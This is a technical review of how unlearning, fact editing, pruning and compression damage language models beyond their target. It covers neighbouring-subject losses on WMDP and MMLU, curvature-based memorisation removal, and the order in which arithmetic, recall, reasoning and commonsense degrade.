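
| Target | Target score | Neighbour | Neighbour score | Neighbour's corrected retention | All MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8% → 27.0% | Mathematics | 34.6% → 29.2% | 0.44 | 58.6% → 57.1% |
| Law | 56.7% → 27.8% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 37.0% | 0.26 | 58.6% → 54.5% |
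| Economics | 60.2% → 27.3% | Econometrics | 45.6% → 41.2% | 0.79 | 58.6% → 55.0% |

In mathematics, Zephyr lost more than half of its margin above guessing, though this figure is rough because the test had only a few hundred questions. The researchers call the change small, and it is small in points, because Zephyr started less than ten points above guessing.

Law and economics also show that testing a neighbouring subject is not always the best way to find damage outside the target. Unlearning law lowered the full MMLU score by 4.1 points, and if every question counts equally, the law questions account for about 3.4 of them. Unlearning economics lowered it by 3.6 points, of which the economics questions account for only about 1.5. Unlearning economics therefore did more damage to the remaining subjects than unlearning law did, even though it did less to its chosen neighbour.

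Other methods did far more general damage to Zephyr, and they differed in which capability broke first. LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training towards random answers and a retain term, lowered the MT-Bench score for open-ended conversation from 7.33 to 1.00, the minimum, while WMDP biology fell only from 63.7% to 59.5%. The model kept 60% of its corrected MMLU score, so it could still pick answers even though it could no longer write well. SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions on forget text away from the original ones, produced a similar pattern. SSD, which shrinks weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, did less damage to conversation and more to MMLU, leaving MT-Bench at 5.48 but only 47% of the corrected MMLU score. Two of these methods came from image classification, and the inventors of a rival method tuned all three, so the results may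 understate how well they can work.

### How damage fades with distance

Exam subjects give only a rough measure of distance. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, built one from text. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten clusters by meaning and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each cluster, which made 100 unlearning runs for each combination of model and method. They then measured perplexity at three levels:

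- **Level 1** is the forget set itself.
- **Level 2** is other passages from the same cluster.
- **Level 3** is passages from the other nine clusters.

The experiments tested gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In all six combinations of method and model, average damage was greatest at level 1 and least at level 3. With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose to 5.20 times its original value on the forget set, 3.80 times on the same subject and 2.42 times on unrelated subjects.

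Gradient ascent damaged unrelated subjects roughly half as much as the target, measured by the logarithm of the perplexity ratio. RMU's damage fell off much more steeply in the WMDP experiments, from a nearly total loss in virology to a loss of about 3% across MMLU. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but RMU, unlike gradient ascent, uses a retain set, so one would expect its damage to fall off more steeply.

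NPO and UNDIAL did much less harm, but they also had less effect on the target. Their perplexity ratios on the forget set were between 1.05 and 1.65, compared with 12.85 for gradient ascent on Qwen. Comparing their side effects with those of gradient ascent therefore means comparing edits of different strengths, as with a weak and a strong steering vector.

Perplexity can rise without any loss of knowledge, so Su and colleagues also wrote closed-book multiple-choice questions from the passages and used them to test the Llama models edited with gradient ascent.

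| Level | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other subjects | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

If each question had four options, retention corrected for guessing was 0.74 on the target subject, 0.89 on related subjects and 0.92 on unrelated ones. The order is the same as for perplexity, but accuracy fell much less than the perplexity figures suggest. The loss on unrelated subjects was still large relative to the intended loss, at about one point for every three lost on the target.

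All three levels consist of encyclopedia text, so the experiment shows how damage spreads between subjects but doesn't test whether arithmetic or reasoning degrades more than recall.

### Predicting the damage beforehand

Since perplexity declines with distance, it should be possible to estimate the damage before running the edit. Su and colleagues defined the quantity to predict as

ρ = log(perplexity ratio on the other text) / log(perplexity ratio on the forget set)

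A ρ of 0 means unlearning did not harm the model's performance on the other text, and a ρ of 1 means it did as much harm there as on the target. Three standard regression methods learned to predict ρ from 80 features of each pair of texts, such as length, variety of vocabulary and the distance between the average sentence embeddings of the two sets. All 80 features can be computed without an unlearned model.

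When the forget set came from a cluster absent from training, the best regression explained 82% to 87% of the variation for gradient ascent and 83% to 85% for UNDIAL. For NPO it explained 82% on Llama but only 53% on Qwen. The strongest feature was the distance between the two averages. Features that compare the texts mattered more than features of either text alone, so the risk from a forget set depends on which other knowledge is considered.

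The method's ability to rank pairs by risk is less certain, because the paper reports two conflicting sets of rank correlations. One reaches 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL. The other, from a control experiment on Llama described as using the same procedure, gives 0.54 and 0.59. In that control, distance alone reached 0.43 and 0.60. Even the lower correlations would help a developer decide which subjects to re-test first, but they wouldn't justify skipping the test. The paper did not test RMU, whose damage may follow different features.

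### The same order across methods and models

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, report results on separate benchmarks for three models and four methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference, an edit to internal representations, and their own method, LOCUS. The target was again WMDP, this time including chemistry. The figures below for ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag show retention corrected for chance. TruthfulQA has versions with different guessing rates, so its column shows retention without this correction.

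| Model and method | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA (plain) | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, gradient ascent | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, gradient difference | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, representations | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, LOCUS | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| Gemma-3-4B, gradient ascent | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 1.77 |
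| Gemma-3-4B, gradient difference | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 1.36 |
| Gemma-3-4B, representations | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| Gemma-3-4B, LOCUS | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Phi-4-mini, gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| Phi-4-mini, gradient difference | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 1.31 |
| Phi-4-mini, representations | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
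| Phi-4-mini, LOCUS | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.05 |

In all 12 rows, scores fall most on ARC-Challenge, which tests school science, followed by MMLU, and least on HellaSwag, which tests commonsense. This is the most consistent order in any experiment so far. The gaps are clear under gradient ascent, but under LOCUS they are about the size of the variation between runs.

The order appears only after correcting for guessing. Under gradient ascent on Qwen, all four accuracy scores fell by between 14% and 17% of their original value. Such even losses are surprising because part of each score comes from guessing, which damage shouldn't reduce. Other details also call for caution. Das and Roy describe the methods as matched at 39% to 40% on WMDP, but Qwen's scores in their main results range from 38.9% to 42.9%. The overall utility scores they give for the three rival methods are higher than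 the separate benchmarks imply. For example, gradient ascent on Qwen has an overall score of 87.4%, although it kept less than 86% of its original score on every benchmark.

In another of Das and Roy's experiments, knowledge that sounds close to the target survived better than knowledge that sounds unrelated. When they removed only hazardous biology from Qwen with LOCUS, its score on hazardous chemistry went from 59.9% to 59.3%, and its cyber score from 61.7% to 61.2%. These subjects kept about 99% of their original scores, while the general benchmarks kept 96% on average. This result doesn't fit the possible explanation that science questions come last and everyday situations first because of their distance from the target.

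Overlap inside the model may be a better guide to what else unlearning damages. On a scale from 0 to 1, Das and Roy found that the directions for the three hazardous subjects overlapped with each other by only 0.08 to 0.10, but with the directions used by ordinary text by 0.19 to 0.32. However, the ordinary-text set can contain four times as many directions, which raises its overlap even if nothing else differs.

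### Protecting the directions that other text uses

Like AlphaEdit, LOCUS is designed to avoid changing the directions that other inputs use. Its first step is to find the parts of the model that matter most to the target. Das and Roy pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic, swap activations between the two, and select the parts where the swap most changes the model's preference for the right answer.

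At each of these places, the main directions in which the paired activations differ form the capability subspace. The main directions in activations for up to 2,048 harmless examples, at most 64 of them, form the utility subspace. LOCUS subtracts from the capability directions whatever lies in the utility subspace, makes the remainder into a set of perpendicular unit vectors Q, and changes the weights to

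W′ = W(I − λQQᵀ)

If an input x lies in the utility subspace, Qᵀx = 0, so W′x = Wx. For example, suppose the utility direction is (1, 0) and the capability direction is (0.6, 0.8). Removing the part they share leaves Q = (0, 1). At full strength, the input (3, 0) stays the same and (3, 1) becomes (3, 0). As with AlphaEdit, anything useful in the second coordinate is unprotected if the harmless examples never used it.

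LOCUS then trains the model briefly to remove what the projection missed. It takes out the part of each forgetting gradient that would affect harmless text, then updates only the 1% of weights in the selected parts that matter most to the target. Dropping the other 99% partly undoes the protection, because two vectors at right angles may not stay that way when most of the entries in one are set to zero, but the measured overlap stayed small, averaging 0.03 to 0.04.

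The protection itself made only a small difference. With the WMDP score at about 43% on Qwen, the model kept 95.7% of its general performance with the protection and 94.8% without it. Choosing where to edit mattered more in Das and Roy's ablations. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* also uses projection, and its method lowered WMDP scores more than RMU did on Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, with slightly higher MMLU accuracy.

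### Models that reason at length

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives an edit more chances to do harm. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) applied RMU and NPO to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy fell on GPQA Diamond and on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME 2024 and MATH-500. The unlearning was also incomplete, because the model's reasoning could still contain hazardous details after its final answers had become wrong.

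A likely reason is that the usual retain set is encyclopedia text, which contains nothing like a long chain of reasoning with second thoughts and corrections. *REDaCT* (2026) includes a chain of thought with each question and answer in its retain set, and it requires unlearning to remove the target from both the reasoning and the answer. This sets a stricter standard for removal, but it also makes reasoning something the retain set should protect.

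### What would a retrained model have lost?

All the losses described so far are measured against the original model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "unlearning" should mean removing the influence of a precisely defined set of training data, and that the result should be compared with a model retrained from scratch without that data, not with the original.

Their main example is a model trained on mathematical reasoning that another company's model had generated, without permission. The data may have taught the model to solve mathematics problems in general. If so, a model that merely refuses to repeat the original solutions has not unlearned anything, and one that has truly unlearned them must get worse at mathematics. On this view the loss is part of the target, and damage is only what goes beyond it:

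damage = retrained model's score − unlearned model's score

Suppose the original model scores 70% on mathematics and a model retrained without the target data scores 62%. If an unlearned model scores 55%, unlearning has done 7 points of damage rather than 15, because removing the data accounts for the other 8. If it scores 66%, it has kept 4 points that it should have lost.

Nobody can retrain a large model for every request, but Yoon and colleagues argue that a definition can be right even when it is hard to apply. They suggest substitutes such as a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint from before the data was added. Others object that a retrained model may give made-up answers, or may still output the forbidden fact because it learned it from other documents. Yoon and colleagues accept both points, but say that a developer who wants a model to stay silent on a subject has a different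 goal and should use a different word for it.

The argument is convincing where a dataset taught a general skill, but it applies to little of the damage described here. The PREUNLEARN forget sets had 50 Wikipedia passages each. Leaving 50 passages out of a language model's training data would hardly change its performance on unrelated subjects, so the losses on those subjects are damage by either standard. A model trained without the WMDP papers would still learn basic virology from textbooks and Wikipedia. The law experiment is less clear, since a model trained without law textbooks might well do worse at jurisprudence, though nobody has measured by how much.

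Yoon and colleagues classify WMDP as capability suppression. This kind of unlearning has no fixed forget set, so there is no model retrained without that data to match. Which knowledge the model should keep is therefore a policy choice. Li, Pan and colleagues aimed to keep general biology, and they count the loss of introductory virology as a failure of their method.

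## Why might arithmetic and factual recall fail before logical reasoning?

After 107 MEMIT edits, Llama-2 lost almost all its closed-book recall but kept most of its commonsense ability. This may be because some abilities depend on parts of the weights that few inputs use, so an edit can ruin those abilities with little effect on anything else. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) express this idea mathematically in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They edited a model to stop it from reciting its training text, and found that the edit also damaged arithmetic and factual recall while logical reasoning survived.

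### Loss curvature

Curvature describes how quickly a model's loss rises as its weights move away from their trained values. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance δ along a direction with curvature κ raises the loss by about ½κδ². A step of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.05 if the curvature is 10, but only by about 0.00005 if it is 0.01. Directions with low curvature are called flat.

The full description of curvature is the Hessian, which has one entry for every pair of weights. A single MLP matrix in OLMo-2 7B, the open model used in these experiments, has about 45 million weights, so its Hessian would have about two quadrillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, replaces it with two much smaller matrices:

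F ≈ G ⊗ A

- F is the Fisher information matrix, which stands in for the Hessian.
- A is the average of aaᵀ, where a is the activation vector that enters the weight matrix. ROME's matrix C is built in the same way.
- G is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output.
- ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other.

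The approximation treats the activations and the gradients as independent. Under this assumption, if v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ and u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, the weight direction uvᵀ has curvature λμ. This direction maps the input's component along v to an output along u, so it is sharp only if inputs often have a large component along v and the loss is sensitive to changes along u.

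### Why rarely used directions look flat

Earlier research had linked memorisation to sharp curvature, because a small change to the weights can break an exact recitation. Merullo and colleagues point out that averaging over many texts reverses this. Suppose a sample has 1,000 texts and the model uses three directions:

| Direction used for | Texts that use it | Curvature for each of those texts | Average over the sample |
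|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Adding numbers | 20 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Reciting one licence notice | 1 | 50 | 0.05 |

Of the three directions, the one for the licence notice has the highest curvature on its own text and the lowest on average. An edit that keeps only directions with high average curvature would keep the grammar direction and remove the other two. The result also depends on the sample. If half of the texts contained sums, the addition direction would have an average curvature of 2.5 and be kept.

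Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the averaging argument on an image classifier small enough to compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly. They trained it on ordinary pictures plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could only memorise. When they kept only the 45 or so sharpest directions in the first layer, accuracy was close to its maximum on ordinary pictures but below 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, the same edit didn't separate the two kinds of image at all.

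Their experiments with wrong labels confirmed that the choice of sample matters. In one of the later layers, the sharpest directions separated correctly labelled pictures from mislabelled ones much better when the researchers computed the Fisher matrix from correctly labelled pictures alone. Their theoretical model also shows how editing could remove a useful ability. If a feature is informative but weak, its direction mixes with the directions that hold memorised noise, so removing the flat directions removes both. A language model could lose arithmetic this way, although they didn't test this.

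### Removing the flat directions from OLMo-2

To make the edit, Merullo and colleagues computed A and G from about 20 million tokens of training text. They then rewrote each chosen weight matrix W as a sum over pairs of eigenvectors and kept only some of the pairs:

W′ = sum over kept pairs of (uᵢᵀWvⱼ) uᵢvⱼᵀ

The edit ranked the pairs by curvature λᵢμⱼ and kept the highest-curvature pairs until they made up 60% of the total. This can discard most of the pairs. If the eigenvalues of G are 6 and 1 and those of A are 5 and 1, the four products are 30, 6, 5 and 1. The largest is 71% of the total, so the edit would discard the other three.

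They edited layers 23 to 25 of the model's 32, changing the two MLP matrices that read from the stream (the gate and up projections). On passages that the unedited model had memorised from its training data, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous historical quotations it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The scores on other tasks fell by very different amounts:

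| Ability | Plain retention |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book recall | 93–99% |
| Closed-book recall | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Memorised text (the target) | 3–16% |

TriviaQA gives the most direct comparison between the two forms of recall. The model's score fell from 78.0% to 64.8% on questions it had to answer from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included a source.

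The edit damaged some technical subjects more than others. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while computer science gained one question, going from 26.1% to 26.3%. Chemistry and business had the next largest relative losses, probably because many of their questions need calculation. Psychology, which depends more on knowledge than on calculation, rose by one point. This rise fits poorly with a general loss of factual knowledge, unless the edited model could still recognise facts it could no longer produce.

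One GSM8K answer shows how narrow the arithmetic loss could be. The problem asks for the total number of sheep in three cities. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly found that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it added them up to 220 instead of 260. Not all of its answers stayed this close to the original model's.

The model mostly lost rare facts. Across 26 factual relations, accuracy on common ones, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original value. The ranking by frequency is only approximate, because it came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. It also measured how readily each relation forms a linear structure, which is related to frequency but not the same.

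### Does the order survive a correction for guessing?

The retention figures don't correct for guessing, which could make logical reasoning look more robust than it is. The next table applies this correction to some tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), the set of difficult problems that Li and colleagues also used. Each task has at most about 250 questions.

| Task | Score from guessing | Before | After | Corrected retention |
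|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 50% | 76.4% | 81.2% | 1.18 |
| Web of lies (who is telling the truth) | 50% | 82.4% | 82.8% | 1.01 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 33% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 1.19 |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 14% | 32.8% | 30.4% | 0.87 |
| Navigate (do these steps lead back to the start) | 50% | 70.8% | 62.4% | 0.60 |
| Tracking shuffled objects, five objects | 20% | 20.4% | 19.2% | No usable margin |
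| Object counting | 0 | 62.4% | 39.6% | 0.63 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0 | 29.2% | 11.6% | 0.40 |

Capabilities fail in mostly the same order after correcting for chance. The model kept nearly all of its margin above chance on logical tasks where it started well above chance, but lost between a third and three fifths of its margin on tasks that require counting or calculation. The correction also lowers retention in MMLU-Pro mathematics from 0.68 to about 0.44. Results for tracking shuffled objects are uninformative because the unedited model was already guessing.

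The gains on logical tasks may not mean that reasoning improved. In an example from Merullo and colleagues, the edited model correctly evaluates "False or not (True) and False" as False, while the original outputs True. Both models first wrongly evaluate "False or not (True)" as True. The original then combines this with the last term using "or". The edited model uses "and", which happens to give the right answer but breaks the order of operations it has just written out.

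The experiment also tested these tasks at only one edit strength, so it can't show which abilities started to decline first. All the task scores come from one 7-billion-parameter model.

### The link between flat directions and losses

The researchers' main evidence for the mechanism comes from the activations. They measured how strongly a task's activations registered on each direction and compared the result with ordinary or memorised text. At layer 22, memorised text registered 23% more strongly than ordinary text on the flattest half of the directions, while ordinary text registered 26% more strongly on the sharpest tenth.

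The same measure roughly predicted which tasks the edit would harm. Activations for memorised text were about 1.6 times as strong on the flat directions as activations for open-book science questions, and the edit barely affected performance on those questions. Activations for two-digit addition and subtraction lay more along the flat directions, and accuracy on those problems fell sharply. TriviaQA resembled arithmetic in this respect, and Boolean expressions resembled the open-book questions.

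This is suggestive, but the published comparison covers only four tasks, and a task's activations can have a component along a direction that the model doesn't need for the answer. A stronger test would remove only the flat directions that arithmetic uses and check whether factual recall still works. The study also has no random-direction control, so some of the decline in arithmetic performance could come from disturbing these layers in any direction.

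Merullo and colleagues also say they can only speculate about why arithmetic depends on flat directions. The model might have memorised many individual sums, or it might have a precise general method for addition that few texts need. In either case, the directions would look flat on average.

### Edits with other aims

The edit was designed to remove the flat directions, so the losses don't show that arithmetic and recall are fragile under every edit. Balanced Subnet (BSN), an older method with the same aim, damaged different abilities. It learns from examples of memorised text which individual MLP weights to switch off. After this edit, the model kept 90% of its GSM8K score and 98% of its TriviaQA score, but its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 58.8% on ordering adjectives and from 84.0% to 66.4% on judging whether statements about sport are plausible. BSN was also a narrower edit, since the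 model could still recite 60% of the historical quotations.

Fact editing is a more demanding test. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) writes new facts along flat directions to limit damage to the model's existing abilities. The method estimates curvature by computing K-FAC from Wikipedia text, removes the part of each training step that lies along sharp directions, and applies the rest to five MLP layers. The table shows retention after writing 3,000 facts into Llama-3 8B Instruct, with the MMLU and ARC-Challenge columns corrected for guessing.

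| Method | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrispEdit | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning in sequence | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| MEMIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

CrispEdit wrote 3,000 facts into a model along flat directions and left its GSM8K score intact, so using these directions need not harm arithmetic. This doesn't refute the account that flat directions hold the model's arithmetic. Adding a little along some of them is a much smaller change than deleting nearly all of them, and the new facts may not overlap with the directions that arithmetic uses. The two groups also edited different MLP matrices in different models. CrispEdit's results include no test of closed-book recall, so recall of old facts could have declined more.

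The other rows give the account mixed support. Ordinary fine-tuning hurt arithmetic but not MMLU, yet it hurt instruction following just as much as arithmetic, which the account doesn't predict. After AlphaEdit, arithmetic and mixed knowledge had fallen by the same proportion. Their retention was also similar with two other sets of facts, at 0.51 for arithmetic and 0.50 for mixed knowledge with one set, and 0.79 and 0.75 with the other. The earlier MEMIT results on Llama-2 also fit only partly, because open-book recall fell sharply too, although it should be robust if the account is right.

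*CurvDelta* (2026) applies a similar restriction to unlearning as well as learning and puts a limit on the harm. If an update ΔW uses only directions with curvature of at most κ, a layer adds no more than

½κ‖ΔW‖²

to the approximate loss on the text being preserved. With κ = 0.01 and an update of size 2, the limit is 0.02. This is an average, however. In a sample of 1,000 texts, an average rise of 0.02 could mean that 20 texts with sums in them each rose by 1, while the other 980 did not change. The abilities most at risk on this account are the ones that such a limit protects least.

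### Pruning and the loss of facts

Pruning makes a model smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. It isn't meant to change any particular behaviour, so any lost ability is a side effect. It also tests fragility without deliberately targeting the flat directions. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters and recorded how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

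| Task | Weights removed within that limit |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA, no source | 30% |
| WebQuestions, no source | 40% |
| TriviaQA, source supplied | 50% |
| Natural Questions, source supplied | 60% |
| Questions whose source contradicts a known fact | 70% |
| Learning a linear rule from examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Learning a decision tree from examples in the prompt | 70% |

Closed-book recall failed well before the model's ability to use information in its prompt. The most reliable evidence is the comparison between questions with and without a source, because both require a written answer and guessing scores nothing. The rule-learning tasks have only two or four possible answers, so the 5% limit allows a larger loss of ability than it appears to. On a two-way task, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 76% stays within the limit but removes 13% of the margin above the 50% expected from guessing.

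The researchers suggest that storing more facts takes more parameters, while learning from the prompt may need only a small general mechanism that serves every task. This closely resembles the later account based on narrow and shared directions. They also found that pruning 60% of the MLP weights in LLaMA-13B reduced accuracy on TriviaQA by 14% more than pruning 60% of the attention weights. They found no such difference for learning a linear rule. These results fit the idea that MLPs store facts, although the MLPs in this model have about twice as many weights as the attention blocks, so pruning the same percentage removes about twice as many weights.

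A more recent comparison seems to show the opposite. von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, concluded that compression largely preserves knowledge and damages reasoning. With half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B removed by Wanda, a pruning method that discards the weights contributing least to a layer's output, the model kept 84% of its knowledge score and 40% of its reasoning score. But most of the knowledge tests were multiple-choice, and the reasoning score combined two sets of mathematics problems with a graduate-level science test. Correcting for guessing changes the picture, as these figures for models with half their weights removed show (SparseGPT is a pruning method that also adjusts the remaining weights):

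| Model and method | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Wanda | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SparseGPT | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

GSM8K scores still fall most in Llama, but in Qwen they hold up about as well as MMLU scores and better than ARC-Challenge scores. Without tests of logic that need no calculation, we can't tell whether the low reasoning scores reflect fragile arithmetic or fragile reasoning. Von Rad and colleagues also found that using reasoning text as the pruning sample improved the pruned models' reasoning scores by up to 50%. As with curvature, a method that uses a sample to decide what to keep can protect an ability better if the sample uses that ability.

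### The same order under random damage

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, provide the broadest test so far. They damaged eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways, and tested 16 short-answer tasks in four answer formats. Four kinds of damage were random: adding noise to the weights, zeroing weights, silencing neurons and removing layers. The other three were Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ, which stores weights at lower precision. They described each task's chance-corrected retention by

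retention ≈ exp(−n × h)

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the task's fragility. If a task with n = 1 keeps 90% of its score, one with n = 4 keeps 0.9⁴, or 66%.

Within a model, the ranking of capabilities by fragility was nearly the same under different kinds of random damage (a median correlation of 0.90) and similar under compression (0.875). Adding noise to every weight matrix doesn't target flat directions, so a stable ranking can appear even without an edit that targets them.

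Wang and Bagci offer a simpler explanation for much of this order. They measured how much more probability the undamaged model gave to the right answer than to the most likely wrong one. Tasks with a smaller margin failed earlier in every model. Fragility grew roughly with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin made a task about four times as fragile. This doesn't rule out the curvature account, because answers that few training texts have exercised may also have smaller margins. Nobody has measured both margin and curvature on the same tasks to see which predicts the losses better.

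Their results agree with those from OLMo on rare facts. Among capital cities that the undamaged model could name, recall lasted longer for those that appeared more often with their countries in a large collection of training text (a median rank correlation of 0.42). The frequency of the answer mattered, but the frequency of the country alone did not. When the answer was a code supplied in the prompt, frequency made almost no difference. Naming well-known capitals was still among the most robust tasks in every model, whereas MMLU knowledge questions were more fragile than average. Whether a study finds factual recall fragile or robust can therefore depend on which facts it tests.

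Arithmetic also became more fragile with each extra number in an addition problem, in all 20 combinations of model and damage that the researchers could compare. But the stable order did not extend to long answers. In a separate test of GSM8K, coding, instruction following and function calling, only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept roughly the same place under both noise and Wanda. GSM8K became more fragile under Wanda in three of the four models.

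None of Wang and Bagci's 16 short tasks tests logical deduction. The evidence that rare facts and longer sums are fragile covers several model families and kinds of damage, but the finding that logical reasoning outlasts them rests mainly on OLMo-2 and one edit. Adding short logic puzzles to the set would test that finding directly.

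## Is commonsense judgement more fragile or more robust?

Results so far are mixed. After 107 MEMIT edits, Llama-2 7B retained commonsense judgement better than closed-book recall, and HellaSwag scores held up better than MMLU scores after unlearning. But Mistral 7B lost most of its CommonsenseQA score after ten PMET edits, while its scores on three other tests remained intact. Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences in the tasks being tested.

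### What the tests ask

These invented items follow the format of each test, with the right answer first:

| Test | Item | Options |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | A man leans a ladder against a house and picks up a bucket of soapy water. He | climbs up and washes a window / folds the water into the ladder / eats the bucket and waves / paints the soap onto a dog |
| PIQA | To stop a door slamming in the wind, | push a rubber wedge under it / push a rubber band under it |
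| WinoGrande | Maria lent Joan an umbrella because _ had left hers on the train. | Joan / Maria |
| CommonsenseQA | Where would you keep milk overnight? | fridge / oven / drawer / bath / letterbox |

On the first three tests, the scoring software usually attaches each option to the question, looks up the probability the model gives to each token of the option, and averages the logarithms:

score of an option = average of log p(token)

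The option with the highest average counts as the model's answer. CommonsenseQA prompts often list the options by letter, as in *O-Edit* (2024), so the model also has to match its answer to a letter. Li and colleagues, who reported the PMET result, had the model write out its answer.

Comparing likelihoods can hide heavy damage. Suppose the four HellaSwag endings score −1.5, −2.1, −2.4 and −2.6. If an edit lowers every score by 1.5, perplexity on this text rises to 4.5 times its old value, but the first ending still scores highest, even though the model may no longer be able to write a usable sentence.

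The benchmark score can also fall when commonsense is intact. If an edit makes the model worse at predicting the wording of the right ending, that ending's score might drop by 0.9, to −2.4, while the runner-up's drops by only 0.2, to −2.3. The model then picks the runner-up, even though its knowledge of ladders hasn't changed.

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of answer format in *The Benchmark Illusion* by pruning half the weights of Qwen3-8B and asking it the same factual questions in different formats. Of the accuracy it could have lost, the model lost 21% when it had to write the answer and 5% when software compared the likelihoods of four options. A commonsense test scored by likelihood therefore has an advantage over TriviaQA or GSM8K, which require written answers, regardless of how robust commonsense judgement is.

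### HellaSwag without the question

A commonsense test item should be unanswerable without its question. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, deleted the question from every HellaSwag item and had ten models choose among the endings alone. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. All ten models got the same 18% of items right without seeing the question. Memorised answers can't be the main reason choices stayed the same, because many of the unchanged choices were wrong.

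The wrong endings are a more likely reason. The original GPT model wrote them, while the right endings come from real video captions and WikiHow articles. Chizhov and colleagues had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check all 10,042 items in the validation set. It found grammar mistakes or typos in the wrong endings of 69% of items, but in the right endings of only 24%. In 85% of items, a wrong ending was implausible by itself, such as one recommending "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" car seats. Length also matters, as Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% when it wasn't.

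These results give a baseline for judging HellaSwag retention. Llama 3.2 1B scored 62% with the question and 47% without it, so it kept 59% of its margin above guessing when the question was removed. For nine of the ten models, that share was between 56% and 65% under likelihood scoring. An edit that stopped a model from relating endings to questions, without affecting its ability to recognize well-formed text, would therefore still show a corrected retention of about 0.6.

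Llama-2's HellaSwag retention of 0.70 after the 107 MEMIT edits is not far above that baseline, so it is weaker evidence of robust commonsense than it first appears. The model did keep 72% of its score on predicting the last word of a passage, so it could still use context to some extent.

The same check gave different results on the other tests. Without the question, Gemma 3 12B kept 74% of its margin on PIQA but none on WinoGrande, where the two options are equally likely until the model reads the sentence. WinoGrande is therefore the cleaner test, but Gemma scored only nine points above guessing even with the sentence, which leaves little room to measure a loss.

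A drop in these scores doesn't reveal much about everyday judgement in general either. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) compared 23 models on four commonsense tests and on eight tasks that require inferences about people, conversations or events. The commonsense scores correlated mainly with performance on two of the eight tasks, which involve tracking a character's false beliefs and following physical changes through a story. No correlation remained statistically significant after controlling for model size, model family and scores on other benchmarks, although 23 models are too few to rule out a real link. The study compared different models, so the relationship could be closer within one model before and after an edit.

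### Cases in both directions

The strongest evidence that commonsense judgement is robust comes from fact editing. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) used MEMIT to write medical facts into Qwen2.5-7B one after another.

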